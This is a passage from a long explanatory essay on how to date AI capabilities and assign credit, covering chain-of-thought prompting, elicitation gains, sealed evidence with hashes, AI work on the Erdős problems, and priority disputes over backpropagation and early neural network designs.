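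| November 2022 | Sentence found by a program | text-davinci-002 | MultiArith | 78.7% | 82.0% |

*GSM8K and MultiArith are sets of mathematical word problems. The "before" score in the last row is for "Let's think step by step".*

These gains are too large to be noise, but the answer format accounts for some of the other gains that Kojima and colleagues reported. In one test, the model had to work out whether a coin was still heads up after several people had or hadn't flipped it. Step-by-step prompting raised its score from 12.8% to 91.4%. Without any steps, changing only the phrase that asked for the final answer raised the score to 53.8%, about what guessing would give. The same change raised the MultiArith score only from 17.7% to 22.7%, so the answer format explains little of the large gain there.

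The scratchpad study had a similar problem. On short computer programs, the 137-billion-parameter model predicted the result 26.5% of the time with a scratchpad and 11% without. But the model kept giving its final answer under the wrong variable name, so the original marking rule would have put its scratchpad score close to zero.

By the end of 2022, the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* had credited chain-of-thought prompting to Wei and colleagues and mentioned scratchpads as earlier work. In April 2026, *The Atlantic* credited the players in an article by Reisner, "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning". The headline overstates what they did, since Wei and colleagues cite research from 2017 that trained a model to write out its reasoning. The players have a good claim to being the first known to get GPT-3 to do this by prompting alone. Their earlier use doesn't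 show that they influenced Wei and colleagues, who presented their method as a combination of the earlier training work with prompting by example.

### Does the capability date from the model or from the prompt?

The best argument for crediting the model is that the prompt did not change its weights. "Let's think step by step" contains no arithmetic, so the skill must have come from training. Wei and colleagues found that examples written by three different people all worked, which suggests that no particular wording supplied the answer. The examples helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more, while smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. Wei and colleagues also had models write a row of dots before answering, or explain the answer after giving it. Neither helped much, so the benefit seems to come from writing out the steps before answering.

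There is also a good case for using the date the prompt was found. Until then, nobody could use the skill, so it had no economic effect. A prompt can also supply knowledge the model lacks. In an experiment from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a model had to judge which of two poems was better, and the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. No model could have guessed this rule. If a user states it in the prompt, the model will do well, but it would be wrong to say that knowledge of the user's taste was latent in the model.

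A useful test is how much of the solution the prompt contains. Kojima's five-word prompt contains almost none, so the skill it reveals should date from the model. Robertson had already divided the problem into parts and assigned each copy of GPT-3 a role, so that capability belongs to the model and the human method together, and dates from when Robertson combined them.

The date also depends on which model people mean. Andy Matuschak's note *Chain-of-thought reasoning* treats the 2022 discovery, 19 months after the GPT-3 paper, as evidence that a public model had been much more capable than people thought. This is an important warning for anyone who tests models before release, but the main GPT-3 results of 2022 came from text-davinci-002, a later version with further training on data up to June 2021. They can't show how well the 2020 model would have done. The players' posts are better evidence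 that the 2020 model had some of the skill, and they imply a delay of about two months.

The threshold can move the date even when the model stays the same. If the threshold is 80% on MultiArith with no worked examples, text-davinci-002 first passed it in November 2022, using the prompt sentence that a program found. If the prompt may include eight worked examples, the same model had already scored 93% in the study published in May.

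### How much elicitation adds

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to measure techniques of this kind on a common scale. They took the score that a model trained with computation C reached with the technique, then estimated the training computation C′ that a model would need to reach the same score without it. The ratio C′/C is the *compute-equivalent gain*.

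Toolformer, for example, was a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the original GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training computation, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training computation more than 20-fold. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the equivalent increase was more than 9-fold for chain-of-thought prompting on many tests, and more than 5-fold for most of the techniques. Any extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, though some techniques made the model 100 times as expensive to run.

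A gain in computation can be converted into time. If developers quadrupled their training computation every year, a fivefold gain would equal about 14 months of growth and a twentyfold gain about 26 months. Someone who tested models without these techniques would date a capability too late by roughly that much.

These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. Many gains were also narrow. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900-fold on tests of following instructions, but no gain on many other language tests. A review of published techniques also tends to leave out the ones that failed.

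Later studies show that developers' own post-training can leave part of a model's ability unused. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* used a task on which pretrained models were far better than people. Five human annotators labelled 100 test examples and got 60% right. Neither prompts with human-labelled examples nor commercial post-training brought out everything the models could do. The prompts may have fallen short partly because only 53.8% of the labels in them were correct.

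Balasubramanian and colleagues transferred the effect of post-training from a small Qwen3 model to a larger one that had not been post-trained, using the same method that had raised a smaller model's mathematics score without training. The larger model's score on a set of exam mathematics problems rose from 61.1% to 71.3%, higher than the 67.8% scored by the developer's own post-trained version. The method worked better where the model had already learned more of the skill in pre-training, which suggests that it mostly brings out existing abilities.

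Failures alone don't show whether a capability is latent or absent, but the amount of further training data the model needs to succeed gives a clue. As *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out, a model with a latent capability may need very little, so people with small budgets may be able to elicit it. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues recommended a "safety buffer", in which protective measures begin before tests show that a model is dangerous.

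### Models that outsiders cannot test

If a developer keeps a model private, outsiders can establish only the latest date by which a capability must have appeared. A public demonstration on 1 June proves that the capability existed by then, but a private model could already have had it in May, even if every public model failed that month.

The safe way to write such a date is with "by". Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that an OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open mathematical problem in May 2026. Outsiders learned from this that AI could do so *by* May 2026. Also, if two developers announce the same capability a month apart, the second may have reached it first.

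A model's knowledge can sometimes give an earliest date for that model. If it can describe an event from March without searching the web, its training can't have ended before March. But this doesn't rule out an older private model with the same capability.

Delays between training and release can also distort a trend. If every developer waited three months, the public trend would have the right slope but be three months late. But if the delay grew from three months to nine over two years, 24 months of private progress would take 30 months to appear in public, and progress would look 20% slower than it was. If delays shrank, progress would look faster than it was.

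### Logs and sealed evidence

A developer can narrow the range of possible dates with its internal logs, as Google DeepMind can for its work on the Erdős problems, a collection of open mathematical questions. A useful log entry contains the full prompt, the output, the time and an identifier for the exact version of the weights. It can show what the system answered, when, and how much help people gave. If the log also includes failed attempts, it can show whether the system succeeded once in two tries or once in a thousand.

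A log can't show that anyone recognised the answer at the time. A correct proof may sit unread among hundreds of wrong ones, in which case the output predates the discovery. The company also controls the files and their timestamps, and may disclose only the entries that help its case. Outsiders have more reason to believe a log if they saw some trace of it before a dispute began.

Scientists have long had ways to leave such a trace without revealing a result. In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram, and gave the solution two years later. But an anagram can have more than one solution. When Galileo sent out an anagram about Saturn in 1610, Johannes Kepler rearranged it into a message about moons of Mars.

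A *cryptographic hash* does the same job better. It is a function that turns a file of any length into a short string, and a common version, SHA-256, gives 256 bits. Changing one letter of the file changes the string completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. A research group could use it as follows:

1. Put the result, the prompts, the logs and a hash of the model's weights into one file.
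2. Add a long random number, so that nobody can guess a short answer and check the guess against the hash.
3. Publish the hash somewhere with a date that the group can't alter, such as a newspaper or an independent timestamping service.
4. Release the file later, so that anyone can recompute the hash and compare.

The match proves that the file existed by the date of publication, but not that the result is correct or that an AI system produced it. A group could publish hashes of ten answers and later reveal only the right one, so it should publish a single hash for the whole set of attempts or state in advance how many hashes it has published.

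An independent tester can fill some of these gaps. Under a confidentiality agreement, the tester could watch the system work, choose some of the problems and keep a sealed copy of the record. The tester could then confirm the date and the amount of human help without publishing the result. A referee was similarly able to vouch for the games against Fan Hui months before the public heard of them.

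## Searching for earlier systems and earlier answers

A published hash can prove that a result existed by a certain day, but not that nobody had it before. Testing a claim to be first means looking for an earlier success. If an earlier system could already do the task, the capability is older than claimed. If people had already published the answer, the system solved nothing new and may only have repeated something from its training data.

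Some of the best-documented searches of this kind are in mathematics, where experts can usually agree on whether an old theorem answers a question. Many concern the Erdős problems. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in papers and letters, and in early 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website. The list had 1,221 problems on 17 October 2026, 576 of them with a known resolution, according to *Erdős problems in the AI era*.

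Bloom marks most of the others "open", but the label doesn't establish that a problem is unsolved. Under a typical open problem, Bloom warns that the label "reflects the current belief of the owner of this website" and that unknown papers may already contain a solution. The date a label changes may also not be the date the problem was solved. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems went from "open" to "solved", but Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* notes that some of the solutions were years old.

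### The ten solutions of October 2025

In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, came across problem 339 and thought it looked too easy to still be open. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, Sawhney asked ChatGPT, which pointed to a paper with the solution. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another eleven.

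Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". According to the news site The Decoder, the wording made it sound as if GPT-5 had produced ten new proofs. "Found" can mean either worked out or looked up, and GPT-5 had looked these solutions up. Bloom, who owns the site that lists the problems, objected that "open" meant only that he didn't know a solution, and that GPT-5 had turned up papers he had missed. Weil deleted the post.

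The looking up was harder than it sounds. Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper that lists many other problems and has about 700 citations, any of which might have held the answer. GPT-5 Pro found the right one at the first attempt, from a screenshot of the problem. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes three more cases in which an ordinary search would probably have failed:

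- For problem 515, a 1984 paper had proved something more general in a different vocabulary, without mentioning Erdős or the question.
- For part of problem 750, a 1982 paper had answered a slightly different question about networks. GPT-5 supplied the short extra step that turned its theorem into the answer.
- For problem 1043, the answer was a side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, which even the published review of that paper had overlooked. Most of the proof was in an earlier paper in German.

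The episode shows that by October 2025, a model could find an obscure published answer when a user gave it only the question. This is a different capability from the one Weil described.

### Google DeepMind's audit of 700 problems

Between 2 and 9 December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini, on the 700 problems then marked open. The team's paper, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), reported the failures as prominently as the successes, on the advice of the mathematician Terence Tao.

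| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems given to Aletheia | 700 |
| Responses that its own checker passed as possibly correct | 212 |
| Responses that people could grade | 200 |
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and answering the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new | 5 |

The third row excludes 12 responses from the second that were too ambiguous to grade, sometimes because the question was open-ended. The five new solutions are 38% of the meaningful answers, 2.5% of the graded ones and 0.7% of the problems attempted. Readers could not have calculated any of these percentages from an announcement that mentioned only the five solutions.

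Fifty of the 63 technically correct responses answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask, often a trivial one. Some problem statements contained a copying error or left out a condition. More often, a technical term had several valid meanings and Aletheia was not given the one Bloom's site used. For problem 75, the site quoted Erdős accurately, but outside experts concluded that Erdős had misstated the problem.

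Feng and colleagues sorted the remaining 13 into four categories.

| Category | Problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous resolution: the first known correct solution | 652, 1051 | 1051: Aletheia proved that a certain kind of infinite sum is always irrational |
| Partial AI solution: the first known answer to one part | 654, 935, 1040 | 935: it answered the second of three questions |
| Independent rediscovery: a correct solution that people later found in print | 397, 659, 1089 | 1089: a remark in a 1981 paper already gave the answer |
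| Literature identification: a published solution that Aletheia located | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 | 705: it cited a theorem that Paul O'Donnell had proved by 2000 |

Only the five answers in the top two rows seemed new. The experts judged that none of them would make a research paper alone. The answer for Problem 935 is at the level of a graduate exercise, and the one for Problem 652 follows immediately from a known theorem. Problem 1051 is a little more interesting, and people and AI systems later worked together to extend its solution into a paper.

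The categories can be hard to separate. Problem 659 is to find a set of points that has few different distances overall but at least three among any four points. A 2014 blog post had essentially the same construction as Aletheia's but skipped one of the arrangements that a full proof must rule out. The team still counted Aletheia's answer as a rediscovery. A less strict team could have called it the first complete solution, which would also have been accurate.

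### Why novelty took longer to check than correctness

After checking the proofs, the mathematicians had to find out whether the solutions were already in print and whether they answered the intended questions. This was the longest and hardest part of the audit. As many as nine solutions had seemed new at one point. That number fell as the team searched the literature and sent its solutions privately to outside experts. None of the drop was due to mathematical errors. Quanta Magazine later reported four new solutions and nine old ones, so the count may have dropped again.

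A mathematician can check a proof by reading it, but establishing that it is new means ruling out every paper, thesis and blog post that might contain it, and one overlooked remark is enough to refute the claim. This is hardest for easy results, because people who solve a minor problem in passing may not publish the solution, or may put it in a remark without knowing that anyone had posed the problem. Feng and colleagues think it "highly plausible" that people had already found all the AI solutions that still seemed new, perhaps as special cases of broader theorems.

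Lean, software that checks proofs written in a formal language, confirms that a proof establishes the exact statement someone typed in. It can't show whether the proof is already in the literature or whether the statement is the one Erdős had in mind. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728*, a formal version of one of the problems, needed an extra condition because the version then on Bloom's site was trivial, but Lean would have accepted a proof of either version.

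A model may have absorbed an earlier solution in training even if nobody can find one in its search history. Feng and colleagues use the term "subconscious plagiarism" for an AI system reproducing published knowledge from its training data without naming the source. The term doesn't imply that the system has a subconscious or intends to copy. For the three rediscoveries, the team read Aletheia's logs and found no sign that it had taken the solution directly from the earlier source. But the logs cover only the run itself, not training. In the run on problem 1089, Aletheia never mentioned the 1981 paper that contains the answer, but it repeatedly mentioned that paper's sequel. The team thinks Aletheia very likely copied the answer from its training data.

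In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan describe asking GPT-5 about a kind of error-correcting code. After several false arguments, it gave an elegant proof that such a code needs at least a certain number of checks. The researchers then found a construction that needs exactly that number, and thought they had settled a question that had interested them for years. But Noga Alon of Princeton had published the same result almost three years earlier, with the same proof that GPT-5 gave. When someone later asked GPT-5 Pro the question in a fresh session, it named Alon's paper.

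An old solution therefore shows who answered the question first, but it doesn't always show what the later system could do. If Aletheia worked out its answer to 1089 itself, it showed the same skill as if nobody had answered the question before. But outsiders can't tell whether it did, so a rediscovery is weaker evidence of when the capability appeared than a solution with no known precedent.

### Problems 333, 397 and 728

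Searches for earlier answers had different results for three announcements made within three weeks. Early on Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate working with his friend Liam Price, posted a proof for Erdős problem 333, which concerns sums of sets of whole numbers. They had used GPT-5.2 and believed this was the first time a language model alone had solved an Erdős problem that no person had solved before. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake and asked the site's members to search the literature more carefully.

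The DeepMind team could correct the claim so quickly because Aletheia had located that paper earlier in December. Erdős wrote the 1977 paper with Donald Newman before he posed the question. He seems not to have noticed that the theorem answered it, so even the person who poses a problem may not know that it has a solution.

Problem 397, posed by Erdős and Ronald Graham, asks whether two products of different central binomial coefficients can be equal in only finitely many ways. A central binomial coefficient is the number of ways to choose m things from 2m. There are infinitely many such equalities. In one of them, the coefficients for m = 3, 4 and 50 have the same product as those for m = 2, 6 and 49. In January 2026 Neel Somani announced a solution by GPT-5.2 Pro. *GPT-5.2 Just Solved a 30-Year Math Problem* (Harvey, 2026) presented it as the solution to a decades-old puzzle.

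It then emerged that Aletheia had found the same counterexample in December. Its team could have proved the date from its logs but chose to cede priority. Later, someone noticed that the problem was essentially the same as one from a 2012 test for choosing China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. That problem already had an answer, and one person on a forum had called it "too easy", so the age of the question was almost no evidence of its difficulty.

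Problem 728 held up better. The problem is to determine how large a + b − n can be if a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. On 4 January 2026, Barreto announced a Lean proof that Aristotle, a tool from the company Harmonic, had produced from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. The site's wording of the problem was vague, and forum members decided that the proof covered only one reading. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend the argument to the reading they had settled on, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a formal proof.

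*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) reports that KoishiChan, a forum user who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, searched for an earlier solution to this one and found none. It adds that no search can rule out an earlier solution and that the finding holds only as of the date of writing.

A close precursor was Carl Pomerance's 2015 study of related questions, which used much the same idea, that the digits of most numbers behave as if they were random. When forum members asked about problem 728, Pomerance replied on 11 January that a modified version of the old argument should give a similar result. *Remarks on the Middle Binomial Coefficient* (Pomerance, 2026) then proved a theorem slightly stronger than the one Sothanaphan had extracted from the AI's proof. Tao had already described the evidence fairly in his first post on the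 result, where he said that searchers had found similar results with similar proofs but not this one. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle gave the first known solution to problem 728, as the forum had reworded it, by a method close to one already in print.

### Tao's caveats

Tao attached several warnings to a public list of AI results on the Erdős problems. The first, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, is that the problems differ in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude", and that nobody has seriously studied many of the easier ones. A problem may have stayed open for 50 years because experts tried and failed to solve it, or because nobody seriously tried. A search for precursors should therefore also look for failed attempts, since a solution means much more if dozens of papers contain partial results than if none do.

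Tao also warned in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that the models were having "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database of AI attempts in which only 1% to 2% succeeded. The audit's rate was similar, at 13 meaningful answers to 700 problems (1.9%), though more than half of those answers were already in the literature.

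Unreported failures make it harder to date a capability, because a first announced success doesn't show that earlier models had tried and failed. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that nobody had systematically compared models on the same problems, so nobody knows when models first became able to prove the announced results. Their remedy is a benchmark of 68 problems that were open in August 2026, which gives every model the same budget and reports failures as well as successes. In his August 2026 essay *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao asks for new places to publish negative and partial results.

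The third warning is that literature reviews are often incomplete. Problem 281 is an example. Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve it in January 2026, and Tao called the result "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI solving an open problem. By the start of February, Feng and colleagues had listed it among results that turned out to repeat earlier literature. Tao considered the AI's proof "rather different" from earlier ones, so the proof itself may still be new.

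### A search procedure for any capability

The same search works outside mathematics. Suppose someone in 2022 claims to be the first to get a language model to solve arithmetic problems by writing out the steps.

1. Describe the task without its current name. State what the system receives, what it must produce and the threshold, then search for that description with a language model as well as with keywords. Igor Pak, a mathematician at UCLA, told Quanta Magazine that ChatGPT finds connections that Google Scholar misses because Google Scholar doesn't search by meaning.
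2. List older names for the task. A search for "chain of thought" would miss papers that call the method a "scratchpad", and game players who had no name for it at all.
3. Search other languages and fields. The answer to one Erdős problem was partly in German, and another was in a Chinese contest. For the arithmetic claim, research on education or on older question-answering programs might contain the same idea.
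4. Look for obscure systems in places without formal publications, such as forums, blogs, theses, old product demonstrations and contest archives. The people making the claim should check their own files too. Martin Hairer, who won mathematics' Fields Medal, contributed a supposedly unpublished problem to a test of AI systems in 2026, but Scientific American reports that an archived copy of Hairer's own website contained a partial proof.
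5. Look for near-equivalent results, and write down what each one lacks. If the missing step takes an expert five minutes, the earlier result is a strong precursor even if it never mentions the task. If the step took years, the new claim may survive intact.
6. Test older systems where they still exist, with the methods that worked on the new one. Record the failures as well.
7. Ask experts, beginning with the people whose work looks most similar. Pomerance recognised the link to problem 728 within days of the proof.
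8. Record who searched, where, with what queries, and the date on which the search ended.

If an earlier system met the whole standard, the claim to be first is false. If it met only part of the standard, for instance with a lower success rate or more human help, the claim should be narrowed. If an earlier paper supplied only the idea, the capability's date can stand, but the paper deserves credit for the method. Who should be credited when an AI system wrote a proof is a separate question.

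If the search finds nothing, how much that proves depends on how good the search was. After the October episode, Bloom, Tao and others began to post failed AI searches on the problems' pages, and *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* calls such a result a "soft certificate" that no published solution exists. A rough calculation shows how soft it is. In the DeepMind audit, eight of the 13 meaningful answers were already in the literature, or 62%. Suppose a search finds an existing solution 80% of the time. If it finds nothing, the chance that there is one anyway is

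(0.62 × 0.2) / (0.62 × 0.2 + 0.38) ≈ 24%

A second search with the same success rate would reduce this to about 6%, but only if the two searches were independent. Searches that use the same keywords or the same language model tend to miss the same papers. The 62% may also be too low, since some of the five apparently new solutions may have precursors that nobody has found.

The 80% is an assumption. A searcher can estimate the real figure by testing the method on problems with known answers, such as 515 and 1043, after removing any mention of the link between problem and answer. The estimate will probably be too high, because answers that people have already found are likely to be easier to find than the rest.

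A good entry for problem 728 would date the full proof to 6 January 2026, name GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, and quote the statement they proved. It would also list Pomerance's 2015 paper as the closest precursor and note that searchers had found no earlier solution by 15 January 2026, the date of Sothanaphan's account. If someone later finds one, the entry will need a new line about priority, but the date of the two systems' proof will stay the same.

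## Crediting methods that were invented more than once

People who search for precursors often find that several people came up with the same method, as happened with Erdős problem 728. The methods used to train today's AI models were also invented more than once, and disputes over credit for them have extended to the Turing Award and the Nobel Prize.

### Multiple discovery and Stigler's law

A *multiple discovery* is one made independently by two or more people or teams. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that the history of science records thousands of them. Some are almost simultaneous, while in others a scientist unknowingly repeats work done years before. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had compiled a list of about 150 cases in 1922.

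Merton argued that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are working on the problem. He pointed out that people, including Friedrich Engels and Albert Einstein, had kept rediscovering this explanation too.

In 1961 Merton had gone further and proposed that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", so that only those made once need a special explanation. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives the example of Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries were still unknown when he died and were made again by other scientists. The proposal is hard to refute because, when a discovery has only one known discoverer, anyone can claim that somebody else would have made it later. Merton himself warned that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody has identified well. Historians know who solved a problem but usually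 not how many others tried and failed.

Merton also explained why a second discovery can still be useful. Scientists often overlook a published finding until somebody rediscovers it, so each independent discovery makes them more likely to notice it. The person whose work they notice may therefore be the third or fourth to have the idea.

Few scientists take this calmly. Merton's rule of thumb was that if a biography says a scientist cared little about priority, it will probably describe a priority dispute a few pages later. One biography calls the surgeon William Halsted indifferent to priority. About twenty pages later, it prints a letter in which Halsted complains that he showed a surgeon in Vienna how to use cocaine as an anaesthetic, and that the man published an article about it without mentioning him.

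Well-known scientists also tend to get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. Merton named this the Matthew effect. He later admitted that his paper on the effect had relied so heavily on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews that she should have been listed as a co-author.

The name of a method is poor evidence of who invented it. In 1980 the statistician Stephen Stigler proposed that no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer. Stigler's law is itself an example, because he credited the idea to Merton, according to LITFL's *Stigler’s Law of Eponymy*. The law is partly a joke, and one counterexample would refute it, but Babylonian mathematicians did know Pythagoras's theorem before Pythagoras.

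### Four rules for credit

Most disputes over methods involve four rules, which reward different kinds of work.

| Credit goes to whoever first... | What this rewards | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Had the idea | Insight | Private ideas are hard to date and may help nobody |
| Published it | Sharing the idea | A thesis that nobody reads counts as much as a famous paper |
| Made it work | Building and testing | Depends on the task and on what counts as working |
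| Showed that it matters | Persuading others to use it | Depends on fame, timing and the price of computers |

Scientists usually credit whoever published first, which gives researchers a reason to share results. Prize committees often favor the last rule because they judge methods after they have become widely used. Different purposes can call for different rules, but a writer who says "X invented" should make clear which rule they are using.

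### How backpropagation works

Backpropagation computes, for each connection weight in a neural network, how much the network's error would change if that weight changed slightly. The list of these numbers is the *gradient*, which the training algorithm uses to adjust the weights.

A slow way to find the gradient is to change one weight, run the network again, note the new error, and repeat for every other weight. NETtalk, a network from the 1980s that learned to pronounce English text, had 18,629 weights, so this would have taken 18,629 extra runs for each update to the weights. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient with one forward pass and one backward pass.

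Suppose a network has one input, one hidden unit between input and output, and one output. The input is 1. It is multiplied by a weight w₁ = 2 to give the hidden unit's value, 2, which is multiplied by a weight w₂ = 3 to give the output, 6. The correct answer is 5, and the error is (6 − 5)² = 1. The backward pass goes like this:

1. A small rise in the output raises the error by 2 × (6 − 5) = 2 times as much.
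2. A small rise in w₂ raises the output by 2 times as much, because the hidden value is 2. It therefore raises the error by 2 × 2 = 4 times as much.
3. A small rise in the hidden value raises the output by 3 times as much, because w₂ is 3. It therefore raises the error by 2 × 3 = 6 times as much.
4. A small rise in w₁ raises the hidden value by the same amount, because the input is 1. It therefore also raises the error by 6 times as much.

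The algorithm then lowers both weights a little, w₁ by more than w₂. It saves computation because step 4 reuses the result of step 3. In a large network, thousands of weights share the same intermediate results.

### Four claims to backpropagation

Each step of backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus, which Gottfried Leibniz wrote down in 1676. But Jürgen Schmidhuber argues in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022) that Leibniz should not be credited with backpropagation, which is an *efficient* way to apply the rule to a large network. Schmidhuber is a computer scientist whose group developed several important kinds of network, and he has campaigned for years to change how the field assigns credit.

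In 1960, Henry Kelley, an American aerospace engineer, published a method for finding the best flight path for an aircraft. Control theorists divided a process such as a flight into stages, then worked backward from the end to find how each earlier control should change. Schmidhuber lists several others who worked on similar methods in the early 1960s in *Who invented backpropagation?* (2014). He calls these methods precursors because they passed information only from each stage to the one before it. They did not handle direct links across several stages, or save work when most possible connections were missing.

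Neural network researchers did not adopt the idea. Frank Rosenblatt wrote about "back-propagating" errors in 1962, but his units could output only 0 or 1. A small change in a weight usually leaves such an output unchanged, so there is no useful gradient, and Rosenblatt relied on improvised rules instead. Bernard Widrow, who had the same problem, later said that his group would have given their "eye teeth" for something like backpropagation.

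**Seppo Linnainmaa** described the general method in his 1970 master's thesis at the University of Helsinki, which included computer code. He was studying how rounding errors build up in a long calculation and did not apply the method to neural networks. The thesis was in Finnish, and an English paper followed in 1976. The essay *backstory of backpropagation* reports that a search of the literature found almost no citations of the thesis before the 2010s.

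**Paul Werbos** said he developed the method in 1971, as a doctoral student at Harvard, while trying to express Sigmund Freud's "flow of psychic energy" mathematically. His 1974 thesis contains the idea, but he struggled to publish it in a paper until about 1982. Schmidhuber credits the 1982 paper with proposing the method for neural networks, while others credit the thesis.

**David Rumelhart**, a psychologist in San Diego, reinvented the method in 1982 without knowing of the others. He began with Widrow's rule for training a single layer and extended it to several layers by treating their units as if they were linear. He recognised only afterwards that the result was a gradient method. His colleague Geoffrey Hinton told him it wouldn't work, tried it briefly, and lost interest. Hinton preferred the *Boltzmann machine*, a network of his own that learned by a different rule, and returned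 to backpropagation after trying for more than a year to make that network work well. He asked ten students whether any would program backpropagation, and they all refused. In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper in *Nature* with experiments in which the hidden units learned useful features of the data.

| Rule | Strongest claim | How another reading changes it |
|---|---|---|
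| Had the idea | Linnainmaa, by 1970 | Kelley in 1960, if a less general version counts |
| Published it | Linnainmaa, 1970 | Linnainmaa in 1976, if a thesis doesn't count; Werbos in 1982, if the paper has to propose it for neural networks |
| Made it work | Linnainmaa, 1970, on rounding errors | Rumelhart's group by 1985, on neural networks |
| Showed that it matters | Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986 | No serious rival |

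Few of the facts in this table are disputed. Schmidhuber writes that Linnainmaa was the first to publish the method, and the essay says Linnainmaa's thesis was "never published", but both describe the same document in Helsinki.

The essay also distinguishes *priority* from *paternity*, which belongs to the work that later research grew from. It credits Linnainmaa with priority only, Rumelhart with paternity only, and Werbos with both. That seems generous to Werbos. He influenced some researchers after 1982, but Rumelhart said that he had "no idea" Werbos had worked on the method, and the surge of interest after 1986 came largely from the *Nature* paper.

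The broader claim "first to train a multilayer network with gradients" fits the Japanese mathematician Shun'ichi Amari well. In 1967, nearly two decades before the *Nature* paper, he proposed training networks with many layers by following the gradient. With a student, he trained a five-layer network, in which two layers could learn, to separate patterns that a single layer could not. Schmidhuber does not count this as backpropagation, which he considers generally more efficient.

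### Associative memory and image recognition

An *associative memory* is a network that recovers a stored pattern from a damaged copy. Suppose it has three units, each set to +1 or −1, and stores the pattern (+1, +1, −1). The weight between two units is the product of their stored values, so it is +1 between units 1 and 2 and −1 for the other two pairs. If the network starts from the damaged copy (+1, −1, −1), unit 2 multiplies each other unit's value by the weight between them and adds the results, which gives (+1 × +1) + (−1 × −1) = 2. The sum is positive, so unit 2 switches back to +1.

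In the 1920s the physicists Wilhelm Lenz and Ernst Ising introduced a model with the same architecture as the Hopfield network, but it could not learn. In 1972 Amari published a version that could, and Schmidhuber notes related work by Kaoru Nakano and Teuvo Kohonen in the same year. John Hopfield published the network again in 1982 and analysed how many patterns it could store. Most people name it after Hopfield alone, in keeping with Stigler's law, though some call it the Amari–Hopfield network.

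Amari has a better claim than Hopfield to having the idea and publishing it first. Hopfield has a strong claim to having shown that it matters, since Hinton developed the Boltzmann machine soon after learning of Hopfield's networks. Hinton's work is better evidence of Hopfield's influence than the name "Hopfield network" is, because it shows that somebody built on what Hopfield did.

A *convolutional* network, used in image recognition, applies the same small set of weights at every position in a picture, so it can recognise an edge or an eye wherever it appears. Kunihiko Fukushima introduced the basic design in Japan in 1979. In 1987 Alex Waibel combined convolution with backpropagation for speech. From 1989 Yann LeCun's team developed such networks for images, including one that read handwritten postal codes.

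Graphics chips later made much larger networks practical. DanNet, a convolutional network from Schmidhuber's group, won a Chinese handwriting recognition contest in May 2011 and a traffic sign recognition contest that August. It won two more contests in 2012, one on image segmentation and one on medical images. AlexNet, a similar network from Hinton's group in Toronto, won the ImageNet contest later that year.

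| Rule | Associative memory | Image recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Had the idea | Amari and others, by 1972 | Fukushima, by 1979 |
| Published it | Amari and others, 1972 | Fukushima, 1979 |
| Made it work | Amari, 1972, by Schmidhuber's account | LeCun's team, 1989, on postal codes; DanNet, 2011, in contests |
| Showed that it matters | Hopfield, 1982 | AlexNet, 2012 |

The last entry is the most contested. Schmidhuber calls DanNet the practical breakthrough and stresses that its conference paper came out in July 2012, five months before AlexNet's success. The contest dates in his table put the gap at less than three months, because the ImageNet deadline was 30 September, but DanNet was earlier either way. The case for crediting AlexNet is that ImageNet tested a thousand kinds of object, so its win was harder to dismiss as a success on one narrow problem.

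Schmidhuber also says that DanNet achieved the first superhuman visual recognition in an international contest, on traffic signs in 2011. This is consistent with networks first matching a trained person on ImageNet in about 2015, since the two claims cover very different ranges of pictures.

### The prizes and the replies

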